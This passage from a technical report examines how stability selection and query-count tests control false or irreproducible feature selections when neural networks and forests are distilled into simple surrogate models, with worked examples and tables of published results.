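If the teacher uses only one of 30 features, this hardly changes the bound. But if it uses 24 and the lasso picks five, the bound at τ = 0.9 rises from 1.0 to 5.2. The condition is harmless when most candidates are irrelevant, as in genetics, but many networks use most of their inputs.

### What counts as a false selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann could define a false selection by a coefficient of zero in a linear model that generated the data. A network has no such coefficients. "False" could reasonably mean at least three things, and each needs a different guarantee:

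| An item is false if | The definition depends on | Available bound |
|---|---|---|
| the teacher ignores it | the teacher, and where the sampler draws inputs | The 2010 bound, if the ignored items are exchangeable |
| the best surrogate of a given size leaves it out | the teacher, the sampler, the loss and the size | The 2010 bound in principle, but exchangeability rarely holds |
| the base selector rarely picks it | the teacher, the sampler, the base selector and the subsample size | Shah and Samworth's bound, for independent rows |

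**Ignored inputs.** *Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) counts an input as relevant if changing it changes the output for some values of the other inputs, a definition that fits a deterministic teacher. Trained networks usually give every input at least a tiny weight, so there are often no ignored inputs. Then no selection can be false, and any bound on the number of false selections holds trivially. The definition is more useful for networks whose designers have pruned some inputs, or for rules, since a rule can include a condition that doesn't affect the teacher's output in the region the rule covers.

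**Items outside the best surrogate.** Zhou and colleagues, in their work on reproducible distillation, define the best surrogate as the candidate with the lowest average loss on the queries. Averaging over all inputs the sampler could draw, instead of one set of queries, gives a fixed target. Belonging to this surrogate is probably closest to what people mean when they call a feature important to a surrogate. Some items always fall outside it, as long as it uses fewer items than there are to choose from.

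This definition depends heavily on the sampler. For f(x) = x² with x uniform between a and b, the best linear slope is a + b. The slope is 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, 3 from 1 to 2, and 0 from −1 to 1, where the best linear surrogate does not use x. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that "it matters where the regressors fall", and Buja and colleagues prove that the best slopes depend on the input distribution exactly when the function is nonlinear.

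The choice of sampler can also change which feature ranks first. For the network F = x₁² + 0.8x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best linear surrogate with one feature uses x₁. If the sampler instead draws x₁ uniformly between −0.25 and 0.75, the best one uses x₂. Two analysts using different samplers on the same network could therefore each report a perfectly reproducible feature and still disagree.

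*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an extreme case. If two inputs are perfectly correlated under the sampler, a surrogate that uses one has perfect fidelity to a teacher that uses the other. Fidelity collapses when the sampler draws them independently. So a report that a feature is stable should also specify the sampler.

The set of rarely selected items is well defined for any teacher, but it depends on the base selector as much as on the teacher. It also changes with the number of queries, because selection probabilities do.

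### When a linear surrogate points to inputs the teacher uses

*High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models* (2015) proves that if the inputs are jointly normal, the true function (here, the teacher) uses every feature that has a nonzero coefficient in its best linear approximation. This holds however nonlinear the function is.

If the teacher ignores a feature and the inputs are jointly normal, that feature's coefficient in a linear fit is zero. The coefficient depends only on the part of the feature that the other inputs cannot predict linearly, and for jointly normal inputs this part is independent of the other inputs. The teacher's output is a function of those other inputs alone, so it is uncorrelated with this part. The same result holds whenever the average of each ignored input, given the others, is linear in them, which includes samplers that draw all inputs independently.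 *Double-estimation-friendly inference for high-dimensional misspecified models* (2019) develops the general idea that a wrong linear model can still support correct conclusions if the inputs are related in a suitable way.

The result gives an analyst a good reason to query with normally distributed inputs. However, a zero coefficient does not prove that the teacher ignores a feature, since a teacher can use x₁ symmetrically and still leave its coefficient at zero. The result also applies only to the best linear approximation with all features available, not to the best one limited to a few. If a teacher computes x₁ + x₂, a third input that it ignores but that closely tracks this sum can be the best single feature, even when all three inputs are jointly normal.

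### Exchangeability and what remains without it

Exchangeability is a property of the null set, so whether it holds depends on how "false" is defined. If the null set is the inputs the network ignores, an analyst can guarantee exchangeability by drawing all inputs independently from the same distribution, provided the base selector disregards column order. This cannot be arranged with measured data. However, independent draws produce combinations that never occur, such as a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and the network's responses to these may be of little interest.

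Samplers that imitate real data preserve the relationships between columns, which break exchangeability. The sepsis network, for example, receives the same variables every hour. If it uses blood pressure at two o'clock but ignores it at three, the three o'clock reading closely resembles one that the network uses, whereas an ignored reading of an unrelated variable does not. Neighbouring pixels have the same problem. Columns that encode the categories of one variable are also related, since only one of them can be 1. As Nouraie and colleagues point out, drawing half of the rows leaves the columns as they were, so subsampling cannot remove these relationships.

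*EqOD* (2026) uses stability selection to identify differential equations from data by choosing among candidate terms, such as the second and third derivatives of the same quantity. Because these terms are correlated by construction, *EqOD* uses the 2010 formula as motivation rather than as a guarantee, and describes a rigorous bound for such terms as an open problem.

Even with independent inputs, items outside the best surrogate are not always equally likely to be selected. Suppose the teacher is x₁² and every input is uniform between −1 and 1. The best linear slope for x₁ is zero, so x₁ counts as null, as do the inputs that the teacher ignores. But its typical chance covariance with the output is 0.22/√m, compared with 0.17/√m for the others, so the lasso will pick it more often. The difference in selection rates is larger when a feature narrowly misses the best surrogate. If the best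 surrogate has five features, the sixth-best is null by definition, but with a moderate number of queries the lasso may pick it almost as often as the fifth.

Shah and Samworth's bounds on rarely selected and missed items do not require exchangeability. They hold for any teacher, as long as the rows are independent. It is unknown whether the shape conditions behind the tighter bounds hold when the labels are exact and the misfit is structured.

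An analyst can fill part of the gap by adding decoys, which are extra columns that the sampler generates but the teacher never receives. The base selector then chooses among the decoys and the real features. Any selection of a decoy is false, so the decoys' selection frequencies measure how often chance alone leads to a selection. Making the decoys by shuffling whole rows of realistic inputs, as in the riboflavin experiment, preserves the correlations among the decoys. However, decoys are independent of the teacher's output, so they will underestimate the selection probability of an input that the teacher ignores but that is correlated with one it uses.

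### Resampling around a fixed neuron

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) apply a similar idea inside a network. Their teacher is a single neuron in an image classifier, and the items selected are concepts such as "signage" or "reptiles". A labelling method compares the neuron's activation with the presence of each concept across a set of probing images and returns the best match. They draw 100 bootstrap samples of the images, run the method on each, and count how often it returns each concept. Starting with the most frequent, they keep concepts until these account for 95 of the 100 runs.

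They tested two labelling methods, NetDissect, which uses the location of a concept within an image, and CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a model trained on images and text. The table gives averages over neurons for three networks:

| Method | Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Frequency of the top concept | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
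| NetDissect | Frequency of the top concept | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The neuron gives the same response to an image every time, so all of this variation comes from the choice of images. Yan and colleagues suggest that location information makes NetDissect more stable. This may be true for two of the networks, but on ConvNeXt-Base NetDissect was by far the less stable method. Resampling took little extra computation because the network had to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

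A theorem also gives a lower bound on the probability that the kept set contains the right concept. It assumes that the images are independent draws, that the right concept is among the candidates, and that its similarity to the neuron exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. The margin rules out near ties, the main source of instability.

The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although every run resamples the same images. If those images happen to favour a wrong concept, most runs will return it, and the true probability of error can be much higher than the formula gives. Shah and Samworth avoid this problem by using disjoint halves of the data, and note that most of their theoretical arguments do not apply to the bootstrap.

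Complementary halves would work here, with the labelling method as the base selector. Each run picks one concept, so q = 1. Some of the concepts kept may be ones that the method picks at most 5% of the time (θ = 0.05). At τ = 0.6, the expected number of these would be at most 0.05 × 1/0.2, or 0.25 per neuron. But this would not help with a case that Yan and colleagues describe, where a neuron seems to detect lung opacity on chest X-rays but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity occur together in the probing images, they will in every half too.

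### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to have checked a false-selection bound on a neural network's pseudo-labels by counting selections that don't affect the network's output. The closest is a simulation by Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, who wanted to find the features that change a treatment's effect. Nobody can observe that effect on one person, because each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. The two researchers therefore fitted a model to estimate the effect and ran selection methods on the estimates, which are effectively pseudo-labels.

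Each of 200 simulated datasets had 1,000 rows and 100 correlated features, 10 of which changed the effect. In the version where the labels came from the true effect function, the lasso and integrated path stability selection found all 10 features on average, with very few false ones. This result is encouraging for selection with exact labels from a fixed function, but the function was linear, so the lasso had the right form and the test left out the main source of misfit.

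In the other versions, the fitted model supplied the labels, always for rows not used to fit it. None of the selection methods, including integrated path stability selection, kept the false discovery rate at its target. More than 80% of the features the lasso selected were false.

A selection counts as "false" here if the feature does not change the true effect. The fitted model may well have picked up noise in its training data and come to depend on many of these features, in which case the selections described the model correctly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that error control for a teacher does not carry over to the process that generated the teacher's training data. It does not show whether the bounds hold for the teacher itself.

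A researcher could easily test this by training a network with half of its inputs disconnected, querying it with both independent and realistic inputs, and counting how many of the disconnected inputs stability selection keeps.

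## Selection frequency and the number of queries

An analyst distilling a teacher can choose the number of queries, and this choice changes the selection frequencies. The lasso may select a feature in 62% of subsamples of 1,000 queries but in nearly all subsamples of 100,000 queries to the same teacher. Since 2018, researchers have developed tests for choosing a number of queries large enough that a fresh sample gives the same surrogate.

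### How often the better candidate wins

Suppose two candidates compete for a place in the surrogate. They could be features, splits or whole trees. For each query, subtract the better candidate's loss from the other's. Over all the inputs the sampler could draw, this gap has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

η = μ/σ

measures how easy the candidates are to tell apart. Averaged over m independent queries, the gap still has mean μ, but its standard deviation falls to σ/√m. For large m the average is approximately normal, by the central limit theorem. The better candidate wins when the average gap is positive, which has a probability of about

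Φ(√m × η)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A ratio of 0.01 is easy to produce. Take two surrogates that predict one of two classes and disagree on 1% of inputs. Exactly one of them matches the teacher on each of those inputs, and suppose the better one does so 55% of the time. Its fidelity is then higher by 0.1 percentage points, and the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so η = 0.01. A sample of 1,000 queries contains only about ten on which the two surrogates disagree, so the winner is not much better than a coin flip. The table gives the better candidate's chance of winning for several ratios:

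| η | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 | m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In stability selection, m is the size of a subsample, which is half the total number of queries. With η = 0.01 and 2,000 total queries, the better candidate would typically pass a threshold of 0.6 but not 0.9, while with 200,000 it would pass both. A selection frequency therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the number of queries.

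For two candidates, the ratio η can also be estimated from the selection frequency, as about Φ⁻¹(frequency)/√m. A frequency of 0.9 implies a ratio of 0.04 at 1,000 queries but only 0.004 at 100,000. With very large samples, a frequency near 1 shows that a difference is detectable, but the difference may be tiny.

A small experiment in *S-LIME* agrees with the formula. Zhou and colleagues used the teacher x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent normal inputs and no noise, and recorded the order in which the lasso added the features. With 1,000 queries, x₃ entered before x₂ in roughly 20% of runs. When the lasso selects between x₂ and x₃, the remaining error is about 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. Their covariances with this error differ by 0.05, and the standard deviation of that difference per query is about 1.8, so η is 0.028. The formula then gives a 19% chance of the wrong order.

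Comparisons between sample sizes should hold fixed q, the average number of items picked. If the analyst instead fixes the lasso's penalty λ, the total squared error grows with the number of queries m while the penalty does not, so adding queries is enough to bring in more features.

### Would a fresh sample agree?

The analyst does not know μ or σ, but can estimate both from n queries. Let d be the observed average gap between the leading candidate and a rival, and let d* be the gap in a fresh sample of the same size. Both vary around μ with variance σ²/n, so their difference has variance 2σ²/n. Given the observed d, the tests treat d* as normal with mean d and that variance. The estimated chance that a fresh sample reverses the order is

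p = 1 − Φ(√n × d / (√2 × σ))

To keep p below a tolerance α, the number of queries must satisfy

n′ > 2z²σ²/d²

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At a tolerance of 5%, z is 1.645, and for d/σ = 0.01 the rule requires about 54,000 queries.

If the analyst knew that the true ratio was 0.01, 27,000 queries would give the better candidate a 95% chance of winning. Doubling the number to 54,000 allows for error in the observed gap. If the true ratio is 0.01, the better candidate then wins about 99% of the time.

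The leader usually has many rivals. The chance that at least one of them overtakes it is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the analyst adds up the p-values and requires the total to stay below α. With 100 rivals, all at a ratio of 0.01, each may contribute only 0.05%, and the requirement rises to about 217,000 queries. With 10,000 such rivals, it is about 390,000. Multiplying the number of rivals by 100 less than doubles the number of queries, whereas halving η quadruples it. These tests need so many queries because of near-ties, and all the published procedures cap the number of queries and accept the current leader when they reach the cap.

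Testing again each time the sample grows raises the risk of declaring a false winner. If two candidates are exactly tied, a single test at the 5% level declares a winner 2% of the time. Over ten rounds with fresh queries, the chance of this happening at least once is 18%, and the declared winner is arbitrary. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, published in 2026, addresses a related problem in trees grown from streaming data. It uses anytime-valid tests, which keep their error rate however often the analyst checks them. On data from a fixed random tree, the standard streaming method made many more splits and its accuracy repeatedly dropped, while the trees with anytime-valid tests improved steadily. The same idea should carry over to distillation, where samples also grow until a test passes.

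### Testing every split in a tree

Zhou and colleagues added the test to CART in their 2018 work on approximation trees. At each node, their algorithm queries the teacher at inputs that reach the node, compares the best split with the other candidates, and draws more queries until the summed chance of reversal falls below 10% or the sample reaches the cap. It drops candidates early if they are very unlikely to turn out best. For lower nodes, the sampler adds noise only to the training rows that reach the node and checks that the new points stay inside the node's region.

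The Gini index is a smooth function of averages over queries, namely the class shares on each side of the split, so the difference between two Gini indices is also approximately normal in large samples. The two splits from the start of the report have indices of 0.320 and 0.343. If they misclassify inputs independently of each other, η is about 0.035. With 100 queries, the better split is selected only 64% of the time, and meeting the 5% rule takes about 4,500 queries.

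The first experiment used a forest of 100 trees, trained on 1,000 simulated rows with five features, and distilled it 100 times into trees with five layers. All 100 runs gave the same structure when queries were capped at a million per node, but not when the cap was 10,000 or 100,000. The distilled trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs, and raising the cap made no significant difference to that figure.

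They then distilled forests for eight real datasets into trees with six layers, using up to 500,000 queries per split. For comparison, they also grew trees from a single sample nine times the size of the training set. Five of the datasets show the range of results over 100 runs:

| Dataset | Different trees, single sample | Different trees, tested splits | Runs giving the most common tested tree |
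|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

Two trees count as the same here only if all their features and cut points match. On the depression questionnaire, every run with a single sample gave a different tree, so 86 matching runs is a large improvement. The results for wine and cars are much weaker, even with half a million queries per split.

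The 10% tolerance applies to each split separately. A tree with six layers has up to 31 splits, and if each had an independent 10% chance of changing, the whole tree would recur in only 4% of runs. Most of the real trees recurred far more often, because clear splits have a much smaller chance of reversal than the tolerance allows and adding up p-values is conservative. To guarantee that the whole tree recurs with 90% probability, an analyst would need a tolerance of about 0.3% per split.

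All the teachers in the 2018 paper were random forests, and a companion rule for when to stop splitting relies on the teacher being one. The published version added a neural network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on breast-cancer data. Zhou and colleagues report that raising the cap on queries from 5,000 to 50,000 again reduced the number of distinct trees. Even the trees grown from a single sample were slightly more stable than those distilled from a forest, which they attribute to the network's outputs being close to 0 or 1. This is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because the network was tiny and the problem was easy.

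The same version tested the sampler. When each run started from a new bootstrap sample of the original rows, adding Gaussian noise to those rows gave more reproducible and more faithful trees than querying the rows alone.

### Testing each step of the lasso

S-LIME, from 2021, applies the test to local linear surrogates. The lasso chooses which feature to add next by each feature's correlation with the remaining error, which is an average over queries of the error times the feature's value. S-LIME compares the top two features at every step and moves on if the chance of reversal is low enough. Otherwise it generates a larger sample, of the size the rule requires, and starts again. Zhou and colleagues left out the summed correction for other competing features because they saw no loss of performance without it.

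They ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on several teachers and compared the selected sets with the Jaccard index. LIME always used 1,000 queries, and S-LIME started at 1,000 and could go up to a cap:

| Teacher | Cap | Top feature: LIME | Top feature: S-LIME | Top five: LIME | Top five: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
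| Small neural network, breast cancer | 10,000 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, first patient | 100,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, second patient | 100,000 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The sepsis network, with 600 candidate features, is the hardest case and shows the largest improvement. Across 50 patients, the average index for the top five features rose from 0.34 to 0.99.

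Some near-ties remained even after testing. For the small neural network, the index was 1.00 for the top four features but 0.74 for the top three, so the runs must have agreed on the four features but swapped the third and fourth. An even split of the 20 runs between the two orders would give an index of exactly 0.74 for the top three, so the two orders were about equally common.

The Jaccard index compares runs with each other, not with the network. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network that processes a time series.

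### When most queries carry no weight

The rule treats all queries as equally informative, but LIME weights them by their closeness to the case it explains, so the rule can be badly wrong for image classifiers. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one image with 16,384 queries each time, and the two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4.

LIME divides an image into regions and switches each one off with probability one half. With 20 regions and the default settings, a query with ten regions switched off gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a query with one switched off gets about 10⁻⁷. A random query has a 1 in 50,000 chance of having at most one region switched off, so 16,384 queries include about 0.3 such queries on average. Nearly the whole sample therefore has negligible weight, and the penalty on the coefficients dominates the fit.

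Tan and colleagues recommend drawing closer queries more often, so that every query can count equally. Their reformulated LIME approaches the same target as the original with far fewer queries. At the default width, however, their formula removes any of the 20 regions in only about two queries per million. An explanation based on such a sample would be stable mainly because the network keeps receiving the same image. Changing the width, or sampling from a different local distribution as they also propose, seems more useful than adding queries.

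### Comparing whole surrogates

Tests on individual splits or lasso steps depend on how the surrogate's algorithm works. In their 2022 work on reproducible distillation, Zhou and colleagues compared complete surrogates instead. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate many candidate surrogates, for example by growing 100 trees on separate sets of queries.
2. Group the candidates by structure. For trees, this means the same feature at each node, whatever the cut points.
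3. Draw n new queries and keep the candidate with the lowest average loss in each group.
4. Compute the chance that a fresh sample would put each of the other groups ahead of the leader.
5. If these chances add up to more than 5%, increase n and start again, up to a cap.

Losses are averages over queries, so the formulas apply directly. Zhou and colleagues tested trees of depth three, falling rule lists and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The teacher was a random forest in every experiment. Each run started with 1,000 queries and could use up to 100,000. The table gives the share of 100 runs that returned the most common structure:

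| Dataset | Surrogate | 1,000 queries | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammography | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% |

For mammography, the most common rule list at 1,000 queries, quoted in the first section of the report, appeared in only 1% of runs with the test. The list with the same rules in a different order rose from 19% to 94%. The ranking by selection frequency at 1,000 queries did not predict this change.

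The test covers only structures generated in step 1. Ten candidates were enough for trees, but symbolic regression needed about 10,000 because its search easily gets stuck.

The method failed for deep trees. At depth seven on the breast-cancer data, it made the structure no more stable, because many trees performed about equally well and the rule required more queries than the computer could handle. Zhou and colleagues also derived an approximate bound on the chance that another round is necessary. Apart from a slowly growing factor, it is

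N × exp(−nη²/2)

where N is the number of candidates and η is the smallest ratio between any two of them. Deeper trees increase N and reduce η, and the smaller η does more damage because it enters as a square inside the exponent.

They also compared the method with its two predecessors at a cap of 100,000. On the breast-cancer data, the most common approximation tree appeared in 14% of runs, compared with 69% in the 2018 paper. The 2018 paper used stricter matching and deeper trees, but also a cap five times as high and a different amount of noise in the sampler. The lower figure may therefore be due to the settings as much as the method.

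On the same data, S-LIME selected the same five features in every run. They appeared in the same order in 93% of runs, and two of them were swapped in the other 7%. On the mammography data, the most common ordered list appeared in 55% of runs and the most common set, ignoring order, in 81%.

The sampler also affects how many queries are needed for reproducibility. When Zhou and colleagues drew each feature independently, depth-three trees became more stable because the candidates differed more on the unusual feature combinations this produces. Those combinations may never occur in practice, so the gain could come from inputs that don't matter.

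### Refitting each split a hundred times

*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) replaces the test with repeated sampling. At each important node, the algorithm draws 100 separate sets of queries, finds the best split on each, and chooses the most common feature and then the most common cut point. The share of sets on which a feature gives the best split is its selection frequency, measured on fresh samples instead of subsamples. An ordinary greedy algorithm grows the rest of the tree, which only has to predict well.

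Voting across separate fits uses queries almost as efficiently as pooling them in one fit. With η = 0.01, a majority of 100 fits on 1,000 queries each would favour the better of two candidates about 99% of the time, compared with 99.9% for one fit on all 100,000. In return for this small loss in accuracy, the analyst sees how close the two candidates were.

In a simulation with a random forest as teacher, eight of the nine important splits used the same feature in all 100 fits, and the ninth did so in 97. This is an easy test because there were only two features to choose from. The other teachers included a support vector machine and an ensemble of eight models. Up to 60,000 queries reportedly took less than a minute per node and were generally enough for fewer than 20 continuous features.

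Lu and Lee also prove that the cut point converges to the best one if the best split is unique, the sampler is uniform and the search is greedy. They claim that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a feature that ranges from a to b, this gives a 95% interval that extends 1.5(b − a)/(n − 1) on either side of the estimated cut. The interval worked in their experiment on a step function, where the cut can miss only by about the distance to the nearest query.

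For smooth teachers the claim looks too optimistic. Suppose the teacher is f(x) = x, with x uniform between 0 and 1. A squared-error split falls midway between the averages of its two leaves, whose standard deviations are proportional to 1/√n for n queries. The cut then has a standard deviation of about 0.29/√n, or 0.003 for 10,000 queries, while the claimed interval extends only 0.00015 on each side. The difference probably arises because the proof weights each query by the distance to its neighbour, which ordinary tree software does not do.

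They set ties aside because two splits almost never perform exactly equally, and either would be a reasonable choice if they did. But a near-tie can still require many queries. At η = 0.001, one split is uniquely best, but the 5% rule requires 5.4 million queries to find it reliably.

### Reproducible structures and false selections

A test on the number of queries controls the chance that the answer changes, but does not limit how many selected items are false. In the earlier example of an ignored input that closely tracks x₁ + x₂, a one-feature surrogate picks that input by a large margin, so a modest sample will pass the test. More queries only push the ignored input's selection frequency closer to 1.

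Stability selection can also become less useful as the number of queries grows. If the base selector picks a fixed number of items and there are no exact ties, every selection probability tends to 0 or 1 as m grows. Shah and Samworth's bound on rarely selected items then tends to zero, and stability selection keeps the same items as a single large fit. It is most useful when the teacher is slow, when the inputs come from a limited set of real cases, or when near-ties remain at any practical sample size.

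In those cases it helps because it works item by item. The five S-LIME lists for the mammography data differ, but three features appear in all of them. Of the rest, "round shape" appears in 94% of runs, "ill-defined margin" in 87% and "spiculated margin" in 19%. A threshold of 0.9 would keep the three shared features and "round shape" and drop the two whose places are in doubt, even though no complete list appeared in more than 55% of runs.

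An analyst can combine the two methods by using a test to choose m and then running stability selection on new queries, with m queries in each half. Reusing the test's queries would be a mistake, because their labels determined when the algorithm stopped.

### Returning several surrogates

If two surrogates remain nearly tied at the cap, picking one hides the tie. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, return a set of models instead. They fit the model to many random subsamples and weight each structure by the share of fits that return it. The usual argmax picks the structure with the largest weight. The inflated argmax, which *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) introduced for predicting classes, also includes structures whose weights are close to the largest.

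Let R_k be the set of weight vectors in which structure k leads every other by at least ε/√2. The inflated argmax returns every k for which the observed weights lie within distance ε of R_k. When only two structures have appreciable weight, it includes the runner-up if it trails by less than ε/√2. When one structure is clearly ahead, it returns only that structure, whereas a rule that always returns the top two would unnecessarily include the second.

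Adrian and colleagues tested this on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells, where the model is a graph of connections between proteins. The two most common graphs appeared in 9.31% and 8.54% of 10,000 subsamples and differed by one connection. The researchers removed each cell in turn and checked whether the new selection had any graph in common with the original:

| Selection rule | Removals that left no graph in common | Average number of graphs |
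|---|---|---|
| Single fit | 45.3% | 1.00 |
| Most common graph | 11.2% | 1.00 |
| Connections with frequency of at least 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.00 |
| Top two graphs | 0.8% | 2.00 |
| Inflated argmax, ε = 0.02 | 0.8% | 1.58 |

The third row is essentially stability selection. It returned a single graph and did nearly as well as the inflated argmax, with about ten disruptive removals compared with six for the inflated argmax. Adrian and colleagues correctly object that its output can also flip when a frequency lies near the threshold, but this rarely happened in this dataset.

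A theorem guarantees that the sets overlap for at least a share 1 − δ of single-row removals, for any data and any fitting algorithm. For n rows, B subsamples that each contain a share ρ of the rows, and a large number of possible structures,

δ = (1/ε²) × (ρ/((1 − ρ)(n − 1)) + 16e²/B)

With the protein settings, this gives a δ of about 69, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1. The researchers had chosen ε to match the stability of the top-two rule. In distillation, n can be large, but B is still a constraint. With 100,000 queries, half in each subsample, and δ = 5%, 10,000 fits require ε = 0.49, so the set includes a runner-up that trails by up to 34 percentage points. A million fits would reduce that margin to 3.6 points.

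The guarantee also covers only the removal of a single query, while two analysts who distil the same teacher usually share no queries. A more direct approach for them is to report every candidate that the reversal test cannot separate from the leader. Adrian and colleagues mention older methods of this kind, which construct a set that contains the best-fitting model with high probability. They avoided these methods because they require assumptions about how the data arose, but in distillation an analyst who draws queries independently from a fixed sampler knows how the data arose.

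A set of surrogates can also show a pattern that can't be seen in item frequencies. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on x₁ + x₃, x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, and x₄ and x₅ are almost copies of x₃. Six pairs of features then fit about equally well. If each pair is selected a sixth of the time, x₁ and x₂ have selection frequencies of 0.5 and the other three features have frequencies of 0.33. Stability selection then keeps nothing with a threshold above ½ and all five features with a threshold of 0.3. The inflated argmax can return the six pairs, which an analyst can report as "one of x₁ and x₂, together with one of x₃, x₄ and x₅".

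## Correlated inputs: when recurrence and use come apart

A surrogate can select a feature on every subsample even though the teacher doesn't use it, because the feature correlates with inputs the teacher does use.

### A feature that stands in for two others

Suppose the teacher computes f = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent and each has a variance of 1. The teacher also receives a third input, which it ignores:

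X3 = 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X2 + 0.53·Z

Z is independent noise with a variance of 1, so the variance of X3 is also about 1. The surrogate is a linear model with a single feature. X1 and X2 each give an R² of 0.50. X3 has a covariance of 1.2 with the output, and the output has a variance of 2, so the R² for X3 is 1.2²/2 = 0.72.

The selector therefore picks X3 over either rival. The ratio η from the previous section is about 0.29 in both comparisons, so this happens more than 99% of the time with 100 queries per subsample and practically always with 1,000. A tree also splits on X3, because a split at its median removes 46% of the variance in the output, compared with 32% for a median split on X1.

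Adding 97 inputs of pure noise brings p to 100. With q = 1 and τ = 0.9, the 2010 bound on the expected number of false selections is 1/(100 × 0.8) = 0.0125. But stability selection keeps X3 almost every time, so the actual expected number is about 1, which is 80 times the bound.

The queries are independent, so the theorem's first assumption holds, but the other two fail. The selector is worse than random guessing because it almost never finds one of the two used inputs, whereas a random guess would 2% of the time. Exchangeability fails because X3 has a selection probability near 1, while the noise inputs have probabilities near 0.

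Violating the exchangeability assumption is enough on its own to make the error bound fail. If the lasso may pick three features, it picks X1, X2 and X3 on nearly every subsample, which is far better than random guessing. The bound on the expected number of false selections is then 9/80, or about 0.11, but stability selection still keeps X3.

Shah and Samworth's bound still holds but doesn't help. It limits how many rarely selected items stability selection keeps. At θ = q/p = 0.01, those items are the 97 noise inputs and the only two inputs that the teacher uses, X1 and X2. Stability selection keeps none of them. The bound doesn't cover X3, because X3 is not rarely selected.

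X3 is still the single feature that best predicts the teacher's output, so it is the right choice for a surrogate that can use only one feature and aims for fidelity. If the surrogate can use two, X1 and X2 are the better choice because together they reproduce the teacher perfectly. A greedy search that starts with X3 and then adds X1 reaches an R² of only 0.78.

### The irrepresentable condition

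Allowing more features does not exclude X3 if the base selector is the lasso. A feature enters the model when its covariance with the remaining error exceeds c = λ/(2m), where λ is the penalty and m is the number of queries. Suppose the lasso has selected only X1 and X2. The penalty shrinks each coefficient from 1 to 1 − c, which leaves an error of c(X1 + X2). The covariance of X3 with this error is 1.2c, which is greater than c, so X3 enters as well.

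The same argument works at any penalty, however small. At c = 0.07, the coefficients of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. The coefficient of X3 shrinks with the penalty but reaches zero only when the penalty does.

The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. For each null feature k, regress k on the relevant features to get coefficients b_kj, and let β_j be the true coefficient of relevant feature j. The condition is

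|Σⱼ b_kj × sign(β_j)| < 1

Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe this condition as sufficient, and almost necessary, for the lasso to find exactly the relevant features as the sample grows. For X3 the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails.

An analyst cannot judge the risk from the correlations between inputs alone, because it also depends on the signs of the teacher's coefficients. If the teacher computed X1 − X2 instead, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and X3 would cause no problem. The condition involves only covariances, so for a nonlinear teacher it applies to the best linear approximation.

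### The randomised lasso

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the randomised lasso as a remedy. On each fit, it draws a random weight W_k between α and 1 for every feature k and penalises that feature by λ/W_k instead of λ. A single fit is of little use, but the selection frequencies over many fits can separate features that the ordinary lasso cannot.

In the example, suppose that each feature's penalty doubles with probability ½. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the multipliers, each 1 or 2, then X3 stays out when

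0.6r₁ + 0.6r₂ < r₃

X3 is left out when its penalty is doubled and at most one of the other two penalties is doubled, which happens in three-eighths of fits. Its selection frequency therefore falls from 1 to 0.625. X1 and X2 stay near 1 if the penalty is low enough to admit them even when doubled. A threshold of 0.9 then correctly keeps X1 and X2 and excludes X3, but a threshold of 0.6 still keeps X3.

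The surrogate must also be allowed more than one feature. If the randomised lasso stops after its first pick, it selects X3 in 62.5% of fits, and X1 and X2 in about 19% each. No feature then reaches a threshold of 0.9, so the method selects nothing instead of making a wrong selection.

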